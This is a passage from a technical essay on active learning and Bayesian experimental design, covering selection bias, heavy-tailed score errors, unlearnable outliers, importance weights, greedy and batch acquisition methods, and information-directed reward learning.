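The ranking doesn't change if $\sigma^2$ is the same for every candidate, but it can reverse if $\sigma^2$ varies. In a pool with a mean score of 0.3 bits and a standard deviation of 0.1, a candidate with an estimate of 0.5 and an error of 0.05 gets a corrected score of 0.46, while one with an estimate of 0.6 and an error of 0.2 gets 0.36.

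The correction is only as accurate as the prior and the error estimates. In the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, one reader says it isn't obvious which prior to use. According to Arbital, a search over a very wide range of options will tend to find any large flaws in the prior or the estimated errors. These problems are less worrying for a pool of candidates than for most decisions, because the learner can use thousands of scores to estimate their mean and spread.

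### When a few errors are enormous

With normal errors, a stricter threshold still selects better candidates on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that this depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger.

Suppose usefulness $G$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score is $M=G+\xi$, and the error $\xi$ is independent of $G$. A candidate with usefulness $g$ passes a threshold $m$ if its error is at least $m-g$. A useful candidate needs a slightly smaller error than a useless one, so the average usefulness of the candidates that pass depends on how much more common the smaller error is. The table gives this average for three kinds of error. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, the exponential errors have a mean of 1, and the power-law errors are at least 1 and exceed $x$ with probability $x^{-2.5}$.

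| Threshold $m$ | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

With normal errors, large values become rare so quickly that even a slightly more useful candidate is much more likely to pass a high threshold. At a threshold of 8, a candidate with usefulness 1 is about 2,000 times as likely to pass as one with usefulness 0. With exponential errors, it is 2.7 times as likely at every threshold above 1, so raising the threshold further stops helping. With power-law errors, it is 5.7 times as likely at a threshold of 2 but only 1.4 times as likely at 8. Nearly every candidate that passes a very high threshold then does so because of a huge error, and huge errors are almost as common among useless candidates as among useful ones. As the threshold increases, the average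 usefulness of the candidates that pass therefore rises at first and then falls back towards that of a random draw.

The outcome also depends on how heavy the goal's tail is. If the error and the goal both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, candidates with extreme scores are usually extremely useful, so selection works very well. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds a similar division for policies trained on a faulty reward. In many cases the trained policy is no better than one that was never optimised, but in others the true utility grows without limit despite the errors.

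None of the cases in the table ends up worse than random selection, but this can happen when the errors depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of usefulness, but a heavier tail for worse candidates. As the threshold rises, average usefulness falls without limit. Real pools may have a milder form of this dependence, because inputs far from the training data can be both the least useful and the hardest to score.

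They also suggest a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation between score and goal is $\rho$, it may be counterproductive to select a smaller share of the candidates than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$. This minimum share is 48% when the correlation is 0.9 and 14% when it is 0.99. Selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Active learning usually selects a far smaller share, such as 0.05% when buying 50 labels from a pool of 100,000. But the rule is much too strict when errors are normally distributed, because stricter selection then never does harm in this model. The rule also can't apply as it stands to BALD in a two-class problem, where every score lies between 0 and 1 bit and no error can be enormous, although scores in regression have no such limit.

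### Noise that looks like information

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more data can reduce it and aleatoric if more data can't. If a fair coin decides a label, the label's predictive entropy is 1 bit however much the learner knows, but its BALD score is zero, like that of candidate B in the earlier table.

The score is zero only if the model has no uncertainty about the coin's bias. If the model starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, BALD is 0.279 bits. It falls to 0.058 bits after ten flips, split evenly between heads and tails, and to 0.007 after a hundred. A learner with a good model therefore requests a few labels for the coin and then queries other inputs.

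That decline depends on the model treating the next candidate as the same coin. In a pool of images, no two noisy candidates look alike. If the model doesn't group them together, each new one will score about as highly as the first, and a large pool can contain more of them than the learner has labels for.

A poor approximation to the posterior can cause the same failure. Practitioners often train several networks, or run one network several times with different random parts switched off, and treat the variation in predictions as uncertainty about the parameters. Networks that have memorised a few random labels may be confident and disagree with each other. If half of them give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, BALD is 0.531 bits, the same as for candidate A in the earlier table and nearly twice the score of a coin whose bias is completely unknown. The formula is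 correct, but no further label will resolve the disagreement it measures here.

In regression, the noise level has the same role. Measuring a quantity with variance 1 gives 0.347 nats if the noise variance is also 1, but only 0.005 nats if the noise variance is 100. A model that assumes a noise variance of 1 everywhere will score both measurements at 0.347 nats.

In reinforcement learning, this is called the noisy TV problem. To encourage exploration, researchers can give an agent a bonus for reaching situations whose consequences it predicts badly. In a maze, this drives the agent into unfamiliar corridors, where its predictions soon improve. But if a television on one wall shows random pictures, the agent can stand in front of it and collect the bonus forever. This is the same mistake as querying the candidate with the highest predictive entropy.

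A better bonus rewards disagreement among several predictors. Suppose the brightness of each pixel varies randomly with variance 1, and each predictor has learned from its own 100 pictures. The best prediction is the average brightness. The predictors' estimates of this average have a variance of only 0.01, while their squared prediction error is still about 1.01. A bonus for disagreement therefore fades as the predictors learn, unlike a bonus for error. As with BALD, the disagreement bonus fails if the predictors memorise particular pictures instead of learning the average.

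### Questions the model cannot learn to answer

A label that isn't random can also be uninformative. If the model can't learn from an example, it will remain uncertain however many labels of that kind it receives.

Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found this in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. They compared random selection with seven other methods, including BALD, predictive entropy and three versions of Core-Set, which looks for a diverse sample. They tested five models on four datasets. Two datasets had pools of 400,000 and 900,000 questions. The other two covered only sports or food, with pools of 5,000 and 4,000 questions and just 20 possible answers, to test whether the size of the task was the problem. None of the seven methods did better than random selection, apart from a slight advantage in one case on the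 sports data, and some did worse.

To find out why, the researchers trained a model on an entire pool and tracked its confidence in the correct answer to each question during training. For 25–30% of the examples, confidence stayed low throughout, which means the model never learned them. The researchers examined 100 such examples from each of the two large datasets, and all of them belonged to recognisable groups. Some questions required reading text in the image, knowledge from outside it, or several steps of reasoning. Others had several possible answers, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds many things. The researchers call these groups collective outliers, because they differ from the rest of the data but the examples within each group resemble each other.

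The selection methods picked many of these examples early and turned to easier ones only when few of the hard ones were left. Uncertainty-based methods chose them because the model couldn't answer them, BALD because the model's predictions for them varied a lot, and Core-Set because they looked different from the examples already labelled. Random selection picked them only in proportion to their share of the pool.

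Whether uncertainty is reducible thus depends on the model as well as the label. The word on a sign isn't random, since a person can read it, but a model that can't read can't predict it any better than if it were random. A score based on the assumption that the model can learn from every label will still count the word as informative.

Karamcheti and colleagues then removed part of the pool and repeated the experiment. They ranked the examples by the model's average confidence multiplied by how much that confidence varied during training, and removed those with the lowest products. When they removed half of the pool, active learning was two to three times as efficient as random selection. The advantage was smaller when they removed 25%, and smaller still at 10%.

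This is good evidence that the composition of the pool matters, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of the outliers. If outliers made up 25–30% of the pool, they were at most 60% of the half that was removed. The product is also low for examples that the model gets right from the start, because its confidence in them hardly varies, so the researchers may have removed many easy examples too. A learner also can't use this method to clean its pool, because it requires a label for every example.

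One of their results suggests another explanation for part of the failure. On the dataset with 400,000 questions, a model that already had half of the labels gained only 2 points of accuracy from the other half, so no selection method could have gained much. Mussmann and Liang (2018) found a similar pattern in a broader test, with logistic regression on 21 datasets. Uncertainty sampling saved fewer labels when the final error rate was higher. For a variant of the method, they proved that the long-run saving is within a constant factor of one divided by the error rate. A classifier that ends up with 1% error, where this ratio is 100, could thus save far more labels than one with 30% error, where it is about 3.

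Active learning can still work when most of the pool is unhelpful. In later experiments by Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth (2025), EPIG beat random selection on pools dominated by irrelevant images, at least when the encoder suited the task. Most of those images were easy to recognise as irrelevant, whereas the hard questions in Karamcheti and colleagues' pools belonged to the task itself. Measuring relevance to the target distribution doesn't help a learner avoid unlearnable examples if that distribution contains them too.

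### A selected sample is a biased sample

Even accurate labels can produce a poor model if the labelled points are unrepresentative. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives an example in which this problem persists however many labels the learner requests. Points lie on a line in four groups, and the learner has to choose a threshold that classifies everything to its left as negative and everything to its right as positive.

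| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Negative |
| 2 | 5% | Positive |
| 3 | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive |
| 4 | 45% | Positive |

The best threshold lies between groups 1 and 2. It misclassifies only the left half of group 3, for an error of 2.5%. But a small initial random sample may well contain points only from groups 1 and 4, and a threshold halfway between them falls in group 3. In every round, the learner queries the point closest to its threshold, which is always in group 3, so it settles on the threshold that divides group 3 perfectly. This threshold misclassifies all of group 2, for an error of 5%. The learner never corrects this because it confidently classifies group 2 as negative and so never queries it.

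The chance of this depends on the size of the initial sample. Ten random labels miss group 2 in 60% of cases, and 50 miss it in 8%. Dasgupta expects the problem to be worse in high dimensions, where there are more places such a group could go unnoticed.

In *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, Mussmann and Liang (2018) explain why the method gets stuck. They show that each query and its update act as a noisy step downhill on the classification error. In Dasgupta's example, moving the threshold left from the middle of group 3 raises the error from 5% to 7.5% before it falls to 2.5% on the far side of group 2, so a method that takes small downhill steps stays where it is. The same result explains why uncertainty sampling can beat training on all the data. Ordinary training minimises a smoother loss, such as log loss, and the parameters that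 minimise that loss may misclassify more points.

Dasgupta's remedy is to keep every threshold that is still plausible and query any point on which two of them disagree. If the learner starts with points from only groups 1 and 4, every threshold between those groups remains plausible, so it will query points in group 2. These methods can still save many labels, but the saving depends on the lowest achievable error rate, $\nu$. When $\epsilon$ is small, getting within $\epsilon$ of that rate takes about $d\nu/\epsilon^2$ labels on randomly chosen points, where $d$ measures the complexity of the classifier. Dasgupta cites a proof that, for some data distributions, any active learner needs at least about $d\nu^2/\epsilon^2$. For those distributions, active learning can reduce the number of labels by a factor of at most about $1/\nu$, the same dependence on the error rate that Mussmann and Liang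 found.

### Correcting the bias with weights

Another approach is to keep the selection method but give less weight to the kinds of points it favours. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights for this. The learner has to choose at random, with unequal probabilities, instead of always taking the highest score. Suppose it buys $M$ labels from a pool of $N$, and the probability of its $m$-th choice was $q_m$. In their preferred estimator, which they call LURE, that label's loss gets the weight

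$$v_m = \frac{M-m}{N-m}+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\cdot\frac{u_m}{q_m},$$

where $u_m=1/(N-m+1)$ is the probability that the same choice would have had if the learner had picked uniformly from the remaining candidates.

Suppose a learner labels 100 points from a pool of 1,000. If its first choice was five times as likely as under uniform selection, that point gets a weight of 0.28. If the choice was a fifth as likely, the point gets a weight of 4.6. The average weight is 1, and every weight is 1 if the learner chooses uniformly. With these weights, the weighted average loss of any fixed model is an unbiased estimate of its loss on the whole population.

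Every candidate must have some chance of selection, because no weight can make up for points the learner never chooses. The straight-line design that measures only at the endpoints fails this condition, so reweighting its data wouldn't help. A simple way to meet the condition is to choose at random some of the time. In Dasgupta's example, a learner that chooses one query in ten at random would query group 2 about once in every 200 labels, and those rare labels would get high weights. The learner would eventually reach the better threshold, though perhaps slowly.

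Farquhar and colleagues tested the weights on a linear regression and on a neural network with about 80,000 parameters. The linear model was too simple for its data. Selection had favoured unusual points, which pulled the fitted line away from the population. The weights moved the line back and improved the test loss.

The network classified handwritten digits. A randomised version of BALD chose its training data from a pool with unbalanced classes and some wrong labels. The weights slightly worsened test loss and accuracy, even though they removed the bias and did not increase the variance of the loss estimate. Weighted training did about as well as unweighted training or slightly worse in three variations of the experiment: one with pictures of clothing, one with another approximation to the posterior and one with balanced classes.

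The researchers attribute this to two biases that partly cancel. A flexible model fits its training data better than new data, which makes its training loss too low. Active learning selects harder points than usual, which makes the loss too high. Removing only the second bias leaves the first with nothing to offset it. Their measurements support this explanation. Overfitting had little effect in the linear regression, but in the network its effect was at least as large as that of selection, and in the opposite direction.

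This shows that the two biases cancel in the estimated loss, but not that the cancellation produces a better classifier. Adding the same amount to the loss of every possible network wouldn't change which one is best. The weights might also not help a flexible model because a network that fits every training label almost perfectly has nearly zero loss whatever the weights are, so the weights have little influence on where training ends. Farquhar and colleagues say their findings agree with earlier doubts about the value of such weights in deep learning.

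Bayesians have a different reason to leave the data unweighted. David MacKay argued in 1992 that how a learner chooses its inputs doesn't matter once it updates its beliefs correctly on the labels. His argument requires a model that contains the true process. The linear regression didn't contain it, and the weights helped there.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend the weights mainly for simple models that are unlikely to overfit, and for highly unbalanced data. They expect less benefit if the training data differ from the test data for other reasons, because the pool that the weights correct towards is then the wrong population. The weights are more generally useful for testing a finished model when labels are expensive. The model no longer changes, so overfitting can't offset the selection bias. With the weights, a tester can concentrate on inputs where errors seem likely without overstating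 the error rate.

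## What is lost by choosing one observation at a time

All the criteria so far score an observation as if the learner would stop after it. Greedy selection always takes the observation with the best immediate score. This can work badly even with the right criterion and exact scores, because two observations may be worth far more together than separately.

This fault differs from a bad criterion, though people easily confuse the two because both lead the learner to collect useless data. The doctor who ordered the number test had a bad criterion. She valued the wrong information, so if she could run only one test, no amount of planning would make her choose the letter test. A short-sighted learner may measure its goal correctly but still go wrong, because it chooses as if it could make only one more observation when it can make several.

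### Diminishing returns

Greedy selection works well when observations have diminishing returns, a property that mathematicians call submodularity. Let $f(A)$ be the value of a set of observations $A$. The function $f$ is submodular if, whenever $B$ contains $A$ and $x$ is outside $B$,

$$f(A\cup\{x\})-f(A)\;\ge\;f(B\cup\{x\})-f(B).$$

An observation then adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains it. If extra observations also never reduce the value, and having none is worth 0, the greedy choice of $k$ observations is worth at least $1-1/e$, or 63%, of the best possible set of $k$. Nemhauser and colleagues proved this in 1978. The argument has three steps:

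1. Suppose the best set is worth $V$ and the learner's current set is worth $f(A)$. Adding all $k$ members of the best set would raise the value by at least $V-f(A)$. With diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least as much, so one of them gains at least $(V-f(A))/k$.
2. The greedy choice gains at least that much too, so each step reduces the gap to $V$ by at least a fraction $1/k$.
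3. After $k$ steps, the gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k\,V$, which is always less than $V/e$.

For two observations the guarantee is 75%, and for ten it is 65%.

Information about all of a model's parameters has diminishing returns if the labels are independent once the parameters are fixed. Given labels $Y_A$, a new label $y$ adds

$$H[y\mid Y_A]-H[y\mid\theta].$$

The first term can only fall, on average, as the learner collects more labels, and the second doesn't depend on them. The gain from $y$ therefore shrinks as the set grows.

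*BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) applies this guarantee to a language-model agent that asks clarifying questions before answering. The agent describes the user's situation with several unknowns, such as what triggers a patient's headaches, and asks the question with the highest expected information gain about all of them together. If the answers are independent given those unknowns, the agent gains on average at least 63% as much information as the best fixed list of questions of the same length. A planner that adapted its questions to the answers might do better than any fixed list. The guarantee also covers information about the agent's whole description of the patient, some of which may not affect the diagnosis.

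### Two bits that are useless apart

Suppose the learner's only task is to determine whether two fair random bits differ. It can read either bit, or run a weak test that gives the right answer about 56% of the time.

| Observation | Information about the target at the start (bits) | Information after reading the first bit (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | 0 | 0 |
| Second bit | 0 | 1 |
| Weak test | 0.01 | 0.01 |

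Reading one of the two bits leaves the probability that they differ at one half, but reading both settles the question. A greedy learner prefers the weak test because a single bit always scores 0. If it has many such tests with independent errors, it never reads the bits. After 51 weak tests, it can answer correctly about 80% of the time, whereas reading both bits would have made it certain.

The gain formula explains what changed. For a narrower target $\psi$, a new label adds

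$$H[y\mid Y_A]-H[y\mid\psi,Y_A].$$

The second term now depends on the labels collected so far, and it can fall faster than the first. Before the learner reads the first bit, knowing whether the bits differ doesn't help it predict the second bit, so both terms are 1 and the gain is 0. Once it has read the first bit, knowing whether they differ would determine the second, so the second term falls to 0 while the first stays at 1, and the gain is 1. The same thing happened in the treatment-effect example, where an untreated outcome had no value until the learner had a treated one.

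Matching the criterion to the goal can therefore lose the guarantee. BALD, which scores information about both bits, does better here than a criterion aimed at the target. It gives each bit a score of 1 and the weak test 0.01, so the learner reads both bits and gets the answer in two steps. But if we add 98 irrelevant fair bits, BALD scores all 100 bits equally, and the learner needs 67 readings on average to get both relevant ones.

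BALD's guarantee covers only its own criterion, so it can be of little use for prediction, as in the Gaussian process example, where almost none of the information was about the predictions. EPIG has no such general guarantee, yet it usually predicts better in experiments. Without the guarantee, greedy selection might do badly, but in many problems it doesn't.

*Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (Fujii and Sakaue, 2019) extends guarantees for greedy selection to a wider class of problems, using a ratio that measures how close a problem is to having diminishing returns. A ratio of this kind gives no useful guarantee in the two-bit example, because the separate gains add up to 0 while the joint gain is 1.

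### A larger example, and an algorithm that solves it

*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) studies a learner that must find which class the true hypothesis belongs to in as few tests as possible, and gives an example of each fault.

In the first case, there are $n$ equally likely hypotheses, each with a test that shows whether it is true. The learner only needs to know whether the last one is true, so one test is enough. Generalised binary search, which chooses the test expected to eliminate the most hypotheses, rates all the tests equally and can take about $n/2$ of them. This criterion is bad because it ignores the classes.

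Their other example defeats criteria that do take the classes into account. Suppose the learner has to find a ten-digit binary number, and there is also a hidden switch. All 1,024 numbers are equally likely, and so are both positions of the switch. The learner has three kinds of test:

- The switch test reveals the position of the switch.
- Each of ten digit tests reveals one digit correctly if the switch is on, and reversed if it is off.
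- Each of 1,024 guess tests shows whether the number is one particular value.

The switch test followed by the ten digit tests finds the number in 11 steps. But at the start, the switch test gives 0 bits about the number, and so does each digit test, because the learner doesn't know whether the digit is reversed. A guess test gives 0.011 bits, so a learner that greedily maximizes information gain chooses a guess. The guess is almost always wrong, and the learner then faces the same choice with one number fewer. It needs about 512 tests on average.

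Choosing each test by its value of information doesn't help, because a guess test raises the chance of naming the number correctly from 1 in 1,024 to 2 in 1,024, while every other test leaves it unchanged. If each combination of a number and a switch position counts as one hypothesis, then with $n$ hypotheses both greedy methods need at least $n/(4\log_2 n)$ times as many tests as the best policy.

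In this example, each hypothesis determines every test result, so the tests have no noise of their own. But for someone who cares only about the number, the switch acts as noise that reverses either all the digit tests or none of them. Tests that share noise like this are more useful together than separately.

Golovin and colleagues' solution is equivalence-class edge cutting, or EC2, which works as follows:

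1. Draw an edge between every two hypotheses that belong to different classes, and give it a weight equal to the product of their probabilities.
2. For each possible result of each test, find the edges it would cut. A result cuts an edge if it rules out the hypothesis at either end.
3. Average the weight cut over the possible results, divide by the cost of the test, and run the test with the highest score.
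4. Remove the hypotheses that the result ruled out, and repeat until no edges are left. All remaining hypotheses then belong to the same class.

In the switch example, the switch test and each digit test cut three quarters of the edges at the start, because they leave only one hypothesis for each number. A guess test cuts about 0.3%. EC2 therefore finds the number in 11 tests. Its criterion measures progress that class probabilities don't show, since ruling out half of the hypotheses in every class leaves those probabilities unchanged but makes later tests more useful.

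The weight that EC2 cuts has an adaptive form of diminishing returns, in which a test's expected gain can only fall as results come in. Golovin and Krause (2011) developed the theory of such problems. When EC2 has to cut a total weight of $Q$ and the lightest edge has weight $\eta$, its expected cost is at most $\ln(Q/\eta)+1$ times that of the best policy. Here $Q$ is at most 1 and $\eta$ is at least $p_{\min}^2$, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely hypothesis, so the factor is at most

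$$2\ln(1/p_{\min})+1.$$

In the switch example this is about 16, although EC2 actually needs no more tests than the best policy described above. Guaranteeing a factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of hypotheses is NP-hard.

*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that when tests are noisy, the learner may be unable to cut every edge even after running every test. Golovin and colleagues deal with this by treating each complete set of test results as a hypothesis and grouping those that lead to the same decision into one class. Later methods extend EC2 to cases where more than one decision is acceptable.

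The drawback of this fix is that $p_{\min}$ becomes the probability of the rarest combination of hypothesis and noise. Suppose the learner with the two bits also has 50 weak tests whose errors are independent. Reading a bit cuts 75% of the remaining edge weight, while a weak test cuts 75.3%, so EC2 runs all 50 weak tests before it reads either bit. It counts ruling out a pattern of errors as progress, even though the errors don't matter. EC2 is therefore most convincing when tests have little noise, or when a few hidden factors explain the noise.

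In their experiments, Golovin and colleagues used EffECXtive, a faster approximation of EC2 that scores a test only by the class probabilities it is likely to produce. Any greedy method that scores tests this way fails on the switch example, so EC2's guarantee doesn't apply to EffECXtive. They simulated people choosing between gambles and tried to identify which of four economic theories described each person. When the theories' parameters were known, EffECXtive did better than information gain, which did better than random selection, while greedy value of information did worse than random selection. When the parameters were uncertain, information gain did slightly better than EffECXtive.

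### When greedy information gain is good enough

*Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) identifies conditions under which greedy selection obtains nearly the maximum possible information, even when repeating a test wouldn't average out its noise. The guarantee depends on how separable the noisy test results are. The paper also gives examples in which they are not separable enough and the greedy learner fails to choose informative tests, which shows that the guarantee needs some such condition.

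Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization*, ask how many yes-or-no tests a greedy learner needs to identify an unknown $Y$. They assume that at every step it can find a test whose chance of a "yes" is within $\delta$ of one half. If $Y$ determines every result, the average number of tests is at most

$$\frac{H(Y)}{h(\tfrac12+\delta)},$$

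where $h(p)$ is the entropy in bits of a yes-or-no result with probability $p$. No strategy can average fewer than $H(Y)$ tests, so greedy selection is nearly optimal when $\delta$ is small.

On a dataset of 200 bird species, $\delta$ was 0.22. If the species were equally likely, the bound would be 8.9 tests, compared with a minimum of 7.6. Even with $\delta=0.4$, the bound is only about twice the entropy. If each result is also independently wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the denominator becomes $h(\tfrac12+\delta)-h(\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the bound for the birds rises to 13.4 tests.

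This helps explain why greedy selection often works in practice, despite examples where it needs vastly more tests than the best strategy. The bound applies when the learner wants to identify everything that affects its tests, apart from independent noise. It doesn't cover the switch example, because the number doesn't determine the result of a digit test and the errors aren't independent, even though every digit test has a seemingly ideal chance of exactly one half.

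### Batches of near-copies

A more common problem is that learners that request labels in batches may choose near-copies of the same example. When a learner requests one label at a time, the model updates after each label, so near-copies of the last candidate lose most of their score. When a learner picks the $k$ highest-scoring candidates from a single round, the model doesn't update between choices, and all $k$ may be near-copies.

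Suppose a pool contains twenty candidates, and the learner wants a batch of ten. Ten of the candidates have values with variance 1 and pairwise correlation 0.99. The other ten have independent values with variance 0.9. The noise has variance 1.

| Batch | Sum of individual BALD scores (nats) | Joint information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten near-copies | 3.47 | 1.24 |
| One near-copy and nine independent candidates | 3.23 | 3.23 |

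Selecting the ten highest scores gives the near-copies, with little more than a third of the information available from the other batch.

*BatchBALD* scores the batch jointly instead:

$$I(y_1,\ldots,y_k;\theta)=H[y_1,\ldots,y_k]-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[y_i\mid\theta]\big].$$

The joint entropy counts information shared between labels only once. The learner builds the batch by repeatedly adding the candidate that raises the joint score most. In the example, it starts with one near-copy, which scores 0.347. A second near-copy would add only 0.206, while an independent candidate would add 0.321. Because the joint score measures information about all the parameters, the 63% guarantee applies to the batch, as long as the scores are exact.

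The joint entropy of Gaussian values is easy to compute from the determinant of their covariance matrix, as Kirsch (2023) explains in *Black-Box Batch Active Learning for Regression*. In classification, it requires a sum over every combination of labels, which means 10 billion terms for ten images and ten classes. Practitioners can sample combinations instead, but the estimates may get worse as batches grow. In *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*, Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023) propose an approximation for large batches that takes less computation.

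Hu and Mussmann (2025), in *Myopic Bayesian Decision Theory for Batch Active Learning*, take a different approach, which they call partial batch label sampling, or ParBaLS. They use it with EPIG:

1. Make several copies of the current model, and have each copy draw a pretend label for every candidate in the pool.
2. Choose the candidate with the highest EPIG, averaged over the copies.
3. Update each copy as if its own pretend label for that candidate were real.
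4. Repeat the previous two steps until the batch is full, then discard the pretend labels and buy the real ones.

With $m$ copies, the sampling error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$ and doesn't depend on the batch size. The method requires $m$ model updates for every candidate it selects, which is practical for the small prediction heads that Hu and Mussmann trained on fixed image representations.

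Their results help separate the effect of the criterion from the effect of the batching method. In three of their tasks, the pool contained many classes, but the test used only two. The learner started with 500 random labels and then requested more in batches of ten. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Selection | CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-100 photographs | Satellite images |
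|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.9 | 77.4 | 19.2 |
| BALD, ten highest scores | 90.4 | 69.4 | 14.5 |
| BatchBALD | 90.2 | 63.8 | 11.9 |
| EPIG, ten highest scores | 94.0 | 88.0 | 28.0 |
| EPIG with ParBaLS | 94.9 | 87.8 | 31.4 |

Switching from BALD to EPIG made much more difference than scoring the batch jointly. BatchBALD removes redundancy, but it still gives credit for information about irrelevant classes, and it did worse than random selection on two of the tasks. On CIFAR-100 and the satellite images, ParBaLS changed EPIG's accuracy by less than the uncertainty in the results. Larger batches should contain more redundancy. In a wildlife task, ParBaLS's lead over EPIG alone was almost zero with batches of ten and about 3 points with batches of 20. But the larger lead was also within the uncertainty, and the learner had started with fewer random labels.

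EPIG with ParBaLS was among the best methods in nine of Hu and Mussmann's ten settings, while EPIG alone was among the best in four. BatchBALD was among the best in three, but they ran it in only seven settings because it was too slow for batches of 20.

ParBaLS still adds candidates one at a time, choosing each as if it were the last. For a batch of two in the two-bit example, it would choose the weak test first.

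### Planning several steps ahead

A learner that considered pairs of observations would solve both the two-bit and the switch examples, but the computation grows quickly with each additional step planned. With 1,000 candidates and two possible labels, choosing one observation requires computing 1,000 scores. Planning two steps requires about 2 million, since the best second observation may depend on the first label, and planning three requires about 4 billion.

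A fixed planning depth can also be too short. If the target is whether the number of heads among ten fair coins is odd, observing any nine coins gives 0 bits about it. A learner that plans nine observations ahead therefore still computes zero expected information gain from looking at any coin.

Another option is to plan before the experiment begins. Deep adaptive design, which Foster, Ivanova, Malik and Rainforth introduced in 2021, trains a neural network to choose each observation based on the results so far. Training simulates complete experiments from the model and adjusts the network to increase the total information they yield. The network can therefore learn to choose an observation that is useless alone but makes later ones informative. During the real experiment, it makes each choice in milliseconds.

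The training takes a lot of computation because it requires many simulated experiments and an estimate of the information each one yields. The usual estimate compares the parameter setting that produced the simulated results with $L$ others, and can't exceed $\log_2(L+1)$ bits. If a policy gathers 10 bits, the estimate therefore needs at least 1,023 comparison settings to reach that value. If the scientist changes the model, she generally has to retrain the network, and if the model is wrong, real results may look unlike anything in the simulations.

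Planning also doesn't correct the criterion. Deep adaptive design normally maximises information about all the parameters, and for that goal greedy selection is already guaranteed at least 63% of the information from any fixed set of observations of the same size. Planning can help more when the target is only some of the parameters, but the information is then harder to estimate, because the probability of the results has to be averaged over all the other parameters.

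## Learning a reward function: which uncertainties change behaviour

A developer who can't write down a formula for good driving can still learn a reward function from human judgements, by showing people pairs of short recordings and asking which is better. The developer first fits a reward model to the answers, which predicts a reward for every state the car could be in, and then trains a policy to earn as much of the predicted reward as possible. The goal is a policy with a high return, meaning the total reward it earns by the people's own standards, so the labels serve the goal only indirectly. Most criteria for choosing the questions consider only the first stage, fitting the reward model.

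Reward models of this kind usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns rewards into probabilities of answers. If recordings $A$ and $B$ have total rewards $R(A)$ and $R(B)$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)}+e^{\beta R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(R(A)-R(B))}},$$

where a higher $\beta$ means more consistent answers. With $\beta=1$, people choose the better recording 73% of the time if the rewards differ by 1, and 88% of the time if they differ by 2. An answer gives at most 1 bit of information, so a developer may need many of them, and it pays to choose the questions well. The standard information criterion is BALD, applied to the parameters of the reward model.

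### Different rewards, same behaviour

Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and the second is twice the first. If two recordings' rewards differ by 1 under the first function and by 2 under the second, the answer to which recording is better gives 0.026 bits about which function is right. BALD includes this information in its score for the question, although both functions lead to the same policy.

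Much more of the waste comes from states that don't affect the choice between policies. The return of a policy $\pi$ is

$$G(\pi)=\sum_s f^{\pi}(s)\,r(s),$$

where $r(s)$ is the reward in state $s$ and $f^{\pi}(s)$ is how often the policy is expected to visit that state, with later visits usually counting for less. The difference in return between two policies is therefore

$$G(\pi)-G(\pi')=\sum_s\big(f^{\pi}(s)-f^{\pi'}(s)\big)\,r(s).$$

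A state that both policies visit equally often drops out of this sum, however uncertain its reward is. A learner needs to know only one number to choose between two policies, even if there are thousands of states, and at most $K-1$ numbers to choose among $K$ policies.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The grid contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, and the robot can ask for a rating of each. It can move only four steps, and more food is always better. Only two routes could be optimal. On both, the robot collects the cherry and can't reach the pear, so the best route depends on whether the person prefers the apple or the corn. The robot needs only those two ratings to choose, but if it tried to learn every reward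 equally well, it would ask for all four.

The next table gives numbers for this example, assuming that the four rewards are independent with variance 1 and that each answer has noise of variance 1. A comparison counts as a noisy reading of the difference between two rewards, as in one version of the method.

| Question | Information about all rewards (nats) | About the two returns | About their difference |
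|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the pear | 0.347 | 0 | 0 |
| Rate the cherry | 0.347 | 0.203 | 0 |
| Rate the apple | 0.347 | 0.203 | 0.144 |
| Compare cherry with pear | 0.549 | 0.126 | 0 |
| Compare apple with corn | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0.549 |

Scoring questions by how much information they give about all the rewards doesn't distinguish the useful rating from the useless ones. Scoring them by information about the two returns rules out the pear but still scores the cherry as highly as the apple, because the cherry's reward affects both returns. Only scoring by information about the difference between the returns ranks the questions correctly.

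### Information Directed Reward Learning

Lindner and colleagues' method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), applies this idea when nobody knows in advance which policies could be optimal:

1. Draw a reward function at random from the current beliefs and find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. Repeat this to build a set of candidate policies. Drawing from current beliefs in this way is called Thompson sampling.
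2. Find the two candidates whose difference in return has the highest entropy. With Gaussian beliefs, this is the difference with the largest variance.
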